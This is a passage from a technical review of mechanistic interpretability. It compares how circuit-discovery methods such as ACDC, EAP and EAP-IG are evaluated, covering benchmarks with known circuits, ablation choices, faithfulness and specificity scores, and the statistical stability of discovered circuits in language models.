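On the 16 networks, Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over nodes or edges. ACDC was clearly better than EAP, with a 0.91 probability that a randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen EAP result. Its advantage was smaller over learned node masks (0.74) and slight over learned edge masks (0.54) and EAP-IG (0.56). The difference from EAP-IG was not statistically significant, but with only 16 networks, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

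The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfect accuracy. This resembles the saturation problem that EAP-IG was designed to address, and would explain why EAP-IG did so much better than EAP. EAP's poor result may therefore be partly due to how these networks were made.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) include one network with a known circuit in *MIB*, a benchmark mainly for ordinary language models. They trained this six-layer transformer to implement the simplified IOI circuit, in much the same way as the InterpBench networks were trained. They included it because they had no tractable way to measure completeness without knowing the circuit. With a known circuit, they can use AUROC, which falls when a method gives low scores to edges that belong to the circuit.

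| Method | AUROC on MIB's known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, averaging over blended activations | 0.81 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over blended inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

The version of EAP-IG that blends inputs did slightly worse than plain EAP on the known circuit, although it did best on average on MIB's ordinary language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) later reported success on those language models from combining several methods.

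Surprisingly, exact patching ranked the correct edges below most of the others. Mueller and colleagues suggest that its scores may be worse because they had to use fewer examples and because it tests each edge separately. Separate testing can't be the whole explanation, since EAP also scores edges separately. Reversing the ranking would have given an AUROC of about 0.72, so the signs of the scores may be part of the problem. This result comes from a single network, on which even random scores missed the expected AUROC of 0.5, so it is not strong evidence against exact patching.

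In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (November 2026), Tan, Maynard and colleagues tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench. Of these, 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce the program's outputs on held-out inputs, and one did not compile within the time limit, which left eight. The check compared only outputs, so passing it doesn't separately confirm that a network has the intended circuit.

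They also found that InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests. Of the 84 existing networks they considered, one was defective and 48 duplicated the circuits of eight others. Many of the programs simply apply a function such as squaring or cosine to each token, which probably explains much of the duplication.

Tan and colleagues then retested the search methods on 16 networks that they had screened for similar programs and circuits. In the table, precision is the share of selected edges that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's edges that the method selected. For both measures, the method could select no more edges than the correct circuit contains. The last column gives the gap between the selected circuit's performance and the full network's, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

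| Method | Median AUROC | Median precision | Median recall | Mean performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 71% | 56% | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 58% | 58% | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 60% | 59% | 0.168 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.855 | 50% | 47% | 0.047 |
| Learned node mask | 0.848 | 50% | 36% | 0.138 |

AUROC can be high even when many of the edges a method selects are wrong, because the circuits are small. The median circuit contains 5.7% of the network's edges, which in a network with 262 edges means 15 edges in the circuit and 247 outside it. At an AUROC of 0.96, the average circuit edge still ranks below about 10 of the outside edges, so wrong edges could fill most of a 15-edge selection. The ranking of the methods also depends on how AUROC is computed. EAP-IG came first when Tan and colleagues used only ten circuit sizes.

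Learned edge masks almost matched ACDC at preserving the network's behaviour, yet half the edges they selected were wrong. EAP was much worse at preserving behaviour but found more of the correct edges. So a low loss on a sufficiency objective is poor evidence that a mask matches the circuit, even in networks trained to have a particular circuit.

Tan and colleagues also trained a graph neural network on networks with known circuits, then used it to predict the circuit of a new network. Even with this supervision, the method, called Graph Circuit Learning, performed worse than ACDC and EAP, with a precision of 53% and a recall of 46%.

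### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, study networks trained only to do a task, with no intended circuit, and count how many explanations pass the usual tests. Their main example is a multilayer perceptron that computes the XOR of its two inputs, using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits had zero error on the validation inputs. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, one per neuron, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit.

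One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose it adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we treat activations above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we put the threshold at 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and searched for them in the network. XOR can be written as "OR but not AND", or as "one input without the other, or the reverse". They counted 56 such formulas that fit in a network of this depth and tested two. Both aligned perfectly with the network, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, and there were 159 ways in total to match their intermediate variables to the neurons.

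The count of 85 circuits overstates the disagreement because the circuits had to be accurate but not minimal, so some may differ only by an edge that has no effect. The 159 alignments are stronger evidence because they passed tests that intervene on internal variables, the kind of test that ruled out {A} and {B} in the OR network. But these tests only cover neurons that the researcher has matched to a variable. Méloux and colleagues note that full causal abstraction also has to account for the rest of the network, which might rule out some of the alignments.

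As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

### The assumption of one correct answer

These counts are grounds for an objection to InterpBench. If trained networks usually have many explanations that pass the tests, a benchmark that accepts only one circuit seems to assume the disputed claim that only one is correct. A method could score lower for finding a different circuit that works equally well.

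The training removes this ambiguity by making one answer correct. Suppose we applied it to the OR network, with a program that has only the variable A and outputs Y = A. When X = 1, swapping A to 0 should change the output to 0, but B keeps it at 1, so the first training step penalises the network. When X = 0, swapping B to 1 changes the output to 1 when it should stay at 0, so the second step penalises it too. A network that satisfies both steps has to ignore B, so {A} is no longer an arbitrary choice between two copies, and a method that returns {B} is wrong.

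This is a good reply, but it covers only the kinds of swap used in training. It doesn't cover zero ablation, or joint swaps in the earlier networks. The labels also apply only to whole heads and MLP blocks, so they can't show which interpretation of the neurons inside a block is right. Training removes the second copy, and with it the redundancy that makes circuits hard to identify in ordinary networks. InterpBench can therefore test whether a method finds a circuit when there is only one, but it provides no evidence that ordinary networks have only one.

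### From small networks to language models

Swapping components distinguishes the circuit from the rest of the network much more clearly in InterpBench's IOI network than in a real language model. In the InterpBench network, swapping a component in the circuit changed the answer in 99% of cases for the median component, and swapping one outside it did so in at most 0.1%. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small, leaving out the first MLP block because its status in the circuit is unclear. Components in the IOI circuit that had been found by hand changed the answer in 2.8% of cases on average, against 0.9% for those outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. A method that easily separates the two groups in InterpBench's network could be less able to do so in GPT-2 small.

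InterpBench's networks also have only one task each, and those built from programs have no normalisation layers. The largest network that Tan and colleagues tested has 1,520 edges, compared with about 32,000 in GPT-2 small. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on large models. The second claim is less secure, because if EAP fails on InterpBench due to unusually small gradients left by the training, it could do better on a model without that problem.

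Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear has to show why. They also found the ambiguity in a larger network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s and has two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three. They could enumerate circuits only in the narrow final part, where 3,209 worked. Each of these can be combined with the whole of the first part, so the full network has at least 3,209 working circuits, though they share most of their edges.

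Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on more tasks, whereas making it larger had increased the number. With the hidden layers fixed at three neurons, the number of explanations fell as they went from one logic gate to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so we can't infer from experiments with a few neurons which effect is stronger.

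## Removing and isolating circuits in trained language models

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary language model, so researchers test a proposed circuit by isolating or removing it. If they found the circuit by training a mask to preserve the output under some ablation, repeating that ablation on similar prompts mostly confirms that the training worked. Passing a test they didn't use to find the circuit is stronger evidence.

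### The choices behind a faithfulness score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation experiment:

- the units of the graph, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or complete paths from input to output
- the replacement value, which can be zero, a mean, noise or a value from another prompt
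- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore clean values in a corrupted run
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

The original score of 87% for the IOI circuit came from mean-ablating nodes and keeping each head only at the token positions where the circuit is supposed to use it. Miller and colleagues varied these settings and found that ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. The median was well above 100% when they kept positions separate, even though separate edges and positions most closely match the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Scores were lower when they ablated with values from other prompts instead of means, or treated all positions alike. Even the order of the names in the prompt and the number of prompts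 used to compute each mean changed the score.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit recovers 98% of the model's performance. If we divide first, the two prompts score 75% and 1,000%, and average about 540%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Dividing first gave substantially higher scores for their circuit, with a few prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent.

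Other published circuits were just as sensitive. One of them recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the language model Pythia-2.8B. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything outside it with values from a prompt about another athlete, its accuracy was 0%, worse than guessing. The other athlete always played a different sport, so the replaced components actively supported a wrong answer. Mean ablation, which doesn't favour any particular wrong answer, gave a far better score. (The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to find where the model looks up the fact, and did not present it as complete.)

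The compiled network that counts the fraction of "x" tokens shows why no ablation setting is simply correct. One of its edges carries each token's position to an attention head. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted inputs, so resampling preserves them and the edge can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys this information, which makes the edge necessary. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the true circuit but searched with resampling, so their three search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

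The choice of ablation is therefore part of the task definition. For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. Under mean ablation, that prediction is assumed, and the circuit only has to account for the choice between names. A faithfulness score supports a sufficiency claim only for the task defined by the ablation used, because a circuit can be right for one task and wrong for the other.

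### Ordinary prompts on which circuits fail

Averaging over prompts can also hide failures that cancel out. Even with the ablation method fixed, the IOI circuit scored above the full model on some prompts and far below it on others.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for failures in three published circuits by examining the worst cases. For each circuit, they combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones to make a million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

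| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a year (greater-than) | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Completing Python documentation (docstring) | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The worst IOI prompts often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The dataset has only eight objects, so others may cause similar failures. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt did not contain it, so some route outside the circuit can carry a parameter name to the output.

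The year circuit did better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. These cases are the worst because a clean prompt with a year such as 1694 allows few completions, while a corrupted one with 1601 allows nearly all of them, so the two distributions are as far apart as they can be.

This is a harsh test, because the clean and corrupted prompts could differ in their objects and places as well as their names, whereas in the original IOI dataset they differed only in names. KL divergence also covers the whole vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues had chosen their heads by the logit difference between two names. The mean of 5.15 shows that under these conditions the circuit's distribution is usually far from the model's, not just on odd prompts. Still, the search for the circuit had not optimised this comparison, so the year circuit's result is more convincing than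 another good average would be.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also prove how many samples such a search needs. With 1,049 independent samples, for example, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. This limits how often large failures occur on prompts drawn from the same templates, but says nothing about other prompts.

### Comparing methods across circuit sizes

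A method that ranks edges can produce a circuit of any size, so testing a single size may favour one method by accident. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. At each size it computes

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference, C the isolated circuit, M the full model, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. An f of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Two scores summarise the curve of f against the share of edges kept:

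- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it rewards components that help the correct answer.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and f = 1. Lower is better, and it penalises a circuit for doing the task more strongly than the model as well as for doing it less strongly.

Suppose a method's circuits have f = 2 at half of the sizes and f = 0 at the other half. Its CPR is 1, the same as for a method that always matches the model, but its CMD is 1 instead of 0. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that MIB's code also ranks edges differently for the two metrics, using signed scores for CPR and absolute scores for CMD, so one run of EAP-IG gives two different circuits. It adds that using absolute scores may include too many edges with negative effects and make the circuit less faithful.

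The table shows CMD for the three combinations of model and task on which Mueller and colleagues ran all of these methods.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned edge mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

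Exact patching did much worse than EAP-IG, the best method on average, on every model except GPT-2 small. It used fewer examples and tested each edge separately, which may explain both this gap and its poor ranking of the known circuit.

The same experiments show how much EAP improves when it searches with the ablation used in the test. MIB tests a circuit by replacing the rest of the model with values from a matched corrupted prompt. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD was 0.03 when it used those values to find the circuit and 0.29 when it used means. It did no better with optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed, scoring 0.30. Optimal ablation replaces each component with a constant chosen to harm the model's performance as little as possible, so that any drop in performance reflects lost information rather than the effect of a strange value. These results don't show that optimal ablation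 finds worse circuits in general, since the test used corrupted prompts.

Newer methods have since outperformed these baselines. In the 2025 competition on MIB, different entries had the best CPR and the best CMD, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* concludes that no entry clearly won. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that RelP's modified gradients rank edges well in Llama 3.1 models, as judged by CMD.

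The learned mask in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) now leads the public leaderboard. The method gives every component a trainable score s. Each training step draws a circuit size k at random and sets each component's switch to σ(s + c), where the constant c is chosen so that the switches add up to k. It then adjusts the scores to increase the circuit's logit difference. A single training run covers all circuit sizes and returns one ranking of components, without a size penalty. In expectation, one step of plain gradient descent gives a form of integrated gradients, so the method can be seen as refining a gradient score with further training steps.

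By September 2026 this method was first on MIB's leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But its training objective is almost the same as the benchmark's CPR. Both use the logit difference and give every circuit size equal weight. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so an average of 5.6 means that these circuits produce a much larger logit difference in favour of the correct answer than the model does. This could be because they leave out components that reduce that difference.

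*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured CMD for the node-level circuits that Arora and colleagues released and found an average of about 0.92 over MIB's 12 combinations of model and task. Random edge circuits in Mueller and colleagues' experiments had a CMD of about 0.7, although nodes and edges aren't directly comparable. The method with the highest CPR is therefore poor at reproducing the model's behaviour.

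Arora and colleagues discuss two flaws in CPR. Overshooting at some circuit sizes can offset failure at others, and large circuits dominate the area. Even a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25, because f has to rise from about 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it. They also propose compactness, the share of prompts on which the circuit favors the correct answer, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale. On this score, their method beat integrated gradients for some types of component and was close behind for others. Overshooting therefore does not fully explain the method's success, though favoring the correct answer is a weaker requirement than matching the model.

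*Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind single answers, instead caps the distance |1 − f| so that extreme values can't dominate an average. It also reverses the scale so that a perfect match scores highest.

A method with a good average score can also fail at small circuit sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC at equal circuit size. In the four larger models they tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG's circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. ACDC has an advantage in this test because it runs the remaining circuit throughout its search, which EAP-IG never does.

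### Pass-or-fail tests

These scores compare methods, but they don't say when a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn three ideal properties into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- **Independence.** After the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
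- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, they add random paths to the circuit and then remove edges from those paths.

The tests covered six published circuits, two of them in compiled networks. The induction circuit in the table continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
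|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled networks | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Passing means only that the data contain no significant evidence against the ideal property, so passing is easier with a small sample. Equivalence also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that is far too strong on half of the prompts and far too weak on the other half would pass.

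Failing a test doesn't always mean the circuit is wrong, either. In the OR network, {A} fails independence because it leaves out B, and {A, B} fails minimality. No circuit in this network passes all the tests, even though we know exactly how it works. Models with backup components will tend to have the same problem, which may be part of the reason the IOI circuit fails.

Shi and colleagues therefore add more flexible tests of sufficiency and partial necessity, which compare a circuit with random ones. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits, and how hard this is depends on how the researcher draws them. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits are far from being random parts of the model, but that some contain unnecessary edges. In two of the circuits, removing 20% of the edges hardly affected how well they approximated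 the model.

None of the searches that found these circuits optimised for the independence test, so the induction circuit's pass is useful evidence. Passing the minimality test adds less, because a search already does something similar when it removes edges with little effect.

### Removing circuits, and the damage to other tasks

Removal is a more independent test than isolation for most learned masks, because their losses reward what the circuit can do alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure it with a score they call kill:

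kill = (m(M) − m(M without C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

"Without" means the circuit's components take their values from the corrupted prompt. A kill score of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every candidate component. But a circuit could get a high score by including components that the model needs for all kinds of text. The other score, net, is the kill score on the circuit's own task, capped at 1, minus the average damage from patching the same circuit on other tasks.

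They tested attention heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks each. Their own method, JuntaLearner, trains a score for every head. It draws sets of heads at random according to these scores, patches each set, and raises the scores of heads whose sets do more damage. The sets shrink during training, so early steps can find heads that matter only in combination and later steps separate their effects. The table gives averages over the 15 model-task combinations, with small circuits weighted more heavily and results capped at 1.

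| Method | Isolated circuit (faithfulness) | Removed circuit (kill) | Removal minus damage elsewhere (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of each head | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

These versions of exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG rank heads by signed scores. The trained methods tend to do better on the test that resembles their training. Matryoshka Attribution, which patches everything outside the circuit, was more faithful than JuntaLearner in 8 of the 15 cases. JuntaLearner, which patches the circuit itself, had the higher kill score in 12. The net score is more informative here because neither method trains on the other tasks, and JuntaLearner had the higher net score in 13 cases. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used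 the test scores to choose JuntaLearner's settings, and its lead over exact patching is very small.

EAP-IG's net score was low because removing its circuits also harmed other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, its circuits were among the best by kill on four of the five tasks, but their net scores were negative on three, meaning that removing them harmed the other tasks more than the target task. Its top heads also recurred across tasks more often than those found by exact patching.

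Backup components complicate removal tests. In GPT-2 small, patching the IOI circuit's Name Mover Heads had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backup heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the experiment while holding various later heads at their clean values so that they couldn't compensate. The Name Mover Heads then had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60. This method works when a backup responds to damage in an earlier head, but not in the OR network, where B's clean value alone is enough to preserve the output.

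Preventing compensation didn't reliably improve the circuits. Holding all eligible later heads fixed during JuntaLearner's training worsened all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the net score but reduced the other two.

### Consistency and specificity across tasks

Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the largest comparison of specificity, also includes MLP blocks and neurons. It covers six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard versions of a school science test. The five models have 2 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

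For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they score every component with EAP-IG or RelP and take the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. They do this for attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which together number between 234 and 1,188 per model, and separately for several hundred thousand MLP neurons. All the tests use zero ablation on 200 held-out examples.

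They measure three properties:

- **Consistency:** the average share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- **Necessity:** how much more accuracy the model loses when they ablate the circuit than when they ablate a random control, as a fraction of its original accuracy. The control comes from outside the circuit and is meant to have the same number of each type of component.
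- **Specificity gap:** the loss of accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean) | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

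Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task. When EAP-IG is used to find the circuits, ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Ablating a neuron circuit mainly harms its own task, but few of the neurons recur from one example to the next.

EAP-IG and RelP partly optimise necessity, because they select components that each have a large effect on their own. They don't optimise consistency or specificity, because they estimate effects on the correct answer to a single task. The neuron circuits' specificity is therefore fairly strong evidence that the scores reflect something particular to the task. High consistency among large components is weaker evidence, since a component that matters for almost any text will also appear in the circuits for most examples.

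The MLP blocks seem to be the main reason for the low specificity. In the two Gemma models, they make up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits on average. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit of 10% of its components has room for about 24, so the circuits for any two tasks are bound to share most of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads sends most of its attention to a marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving MLP blocks out of their removal tests. On IOI in GPT-2 small, patching the first MLP block alone had destroyed performance on every task.

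This also weakens the necessity result for EAP-IG. At this circuit size, its circuits contain more than half of the MLP blocks in each of the five models, and the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28. Too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit for an exactly matched control. Some of the measured necessity may therefore come from removing more MLP blocks than the control does. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't use the control.

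Setting aside the components that two circuits share doesn't usually leave a circuit specific to one task. In most cases, ablating the shared components did the most damage, and ablating the components found only in one task's circuit harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

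The choice of ablation made little difference to these conclusions, whereas Miller and colleagues found that it mattered for faithfulness. When Li and Subramani replaced zeros with averages over corrupted prompts, the component-level gaps were 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP, and the neuron-level gaps were 36.1 and 30.7. Accuracy losses under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for components and at least 0.80 for neurons.

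They also tried features from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations using a few features from a large set. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about ten times smaller than neuron circuits, but about as specific and only slightly more consistent. On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between examples. Averaging over examples had therefore removed the features that select the name.

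A circuit can be part of the mechanism for a task without being specific to that task. The model may use the same MLP blocks for addition and for science questions, in which case a complete account of either task would include them. But such a circuit reveals little about how the model does one task rather than another, and removing it is a poor way to disable a single behaviour. Larger models might have more separate circuits, and none of these tasks involves long answers or multi-step reasoning.

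The disagreement between the two scoring methods is harder to reconcile with the claim that these circuits are the model's mechanisms. For the same model and task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG's bias toward MLP blocks probably explains much of this, but a bias in the scoring method doesn't show how the model does the task.

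## Repeating the discovery with other data and settings

A published circuit usually comes from one dataset and one choice of settings. Another researcher who used new prompts of the same kind, or different but equally reasonable settings, might get a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat this as an estimation problem, like asking how much a poll's result would change if the pollster had called different people.

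### An average, a sample and a cut-off

Let S(e, x, x′) be the indirect effect of edge e on one pair of clean and corrupted prompts. The target is its average over all the pairs that could represent the task, μₑ. Nobody can run them all, so the researcher averages over a sample and keeps the edges with the highest averages. With a gradient method, each edge's score on one prompt pair has three parts:

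score = μₑ + (this pair's effect − μₑ) + (gradient estimate − this pair's effect)

The second part is real variation in how much an edge matters from prompt to prompt, which averages out as the sample grows. The third part is approximation error, which averages out only if the errors on different prompts cancel. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so much of it may remain even with a larger sample.

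Small errors in the estimated effects can change which edges pass the cut-off, and so change the circuit. Suppose two edges near the cut-off have average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and each effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.1, or about 10%. If the two effects vary independently, the weaker edge will rank higher in about 44% of samples, and a cut-off that falls between the two will then keep it instead of the stronger edge.

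### Exact effects and gradient estimates

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts for IOI and the year-completion task (greater-than). The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across prompts divided by the mean) was often close to 0.5 for the exact effects and above 1 for EAP's estimates. They conclude that an edge's effect varies a lot between prompts and that the gradient approximation adds noise.

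These figures are for single prompts, though. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. EAP's scores generally had a lower standard deviation than the exact effects. Their coefficient of variation was higher because their mean was lower by an even larger proportion, so part of the apparent extra noise comes from EAP underestimating the effects.

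### Resampling the prompts

To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some repeated and others were left out. They also generated new datasets and, for two of the three tasks, paraphrased the prompts. The table shows the average Jaccard overlap between the resulting circuits, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The figure in brackets is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

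| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.51 (18%) | 0.85 (17%) |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (69%) | 0.76 (22%) | 0.74 (18%) |
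| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) | – |
| Subject–verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 (75%) | 0.77 (74%) | – |

The averages are 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than replacing them did, which is odd because a bootstrap sample is supposed to imitate a new dataset of the same size. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the error also fell from 66% to 15%. The experiments therefore probably differed in something besides the choice of prompts, and the bootstrap figures may overstate how much a circuit would change with new data.

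Many of the Llama circuits also fail the more basic test of faithfulness. On subject–verb agreement, they disagree with the model on about three quarters of the prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In these experiments, only GPT-2 small's circuit for subject–verb agreement meets this standard, and it has just one edge.

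### Changing the method on the same data

Different versions of a method can produce circuits that differ even more than those found from different samples. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG combined scores by their median, patched in corrupted values, and returned 10 edges. Another summed the scores, patched in means, and returned 28 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges, even though they disagreed with the model at similar rates, each on about a fifth of the prompts.

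When Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings together on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the searches mostly agreed on a small region of the graph but not on which edges within it to keep. Together, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Ninety-four edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the edge from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output appeared in 92%. Because Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally, it could be low even if the circuits share a stable core of important edges.

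Another experiment changed the corrupted input by adding random noise to the token embeddings at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges changed with the noise strength, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. In a nonlinear network, an edge can matter for a small disturbance and not for a large one, so these changes reflect a change in μₑ itself rather than estimation error.

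### Thousands of defensible choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asks whether two competent analysts using the same circuit discovery tool would give compatible accounts of how a model reaches decisions, which the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document. Before the main experiment, Mahale registered a grid of discovery objectives, ablation methods, corrupted prompts, metrics, size thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from a published implementation. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a result, and in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold.

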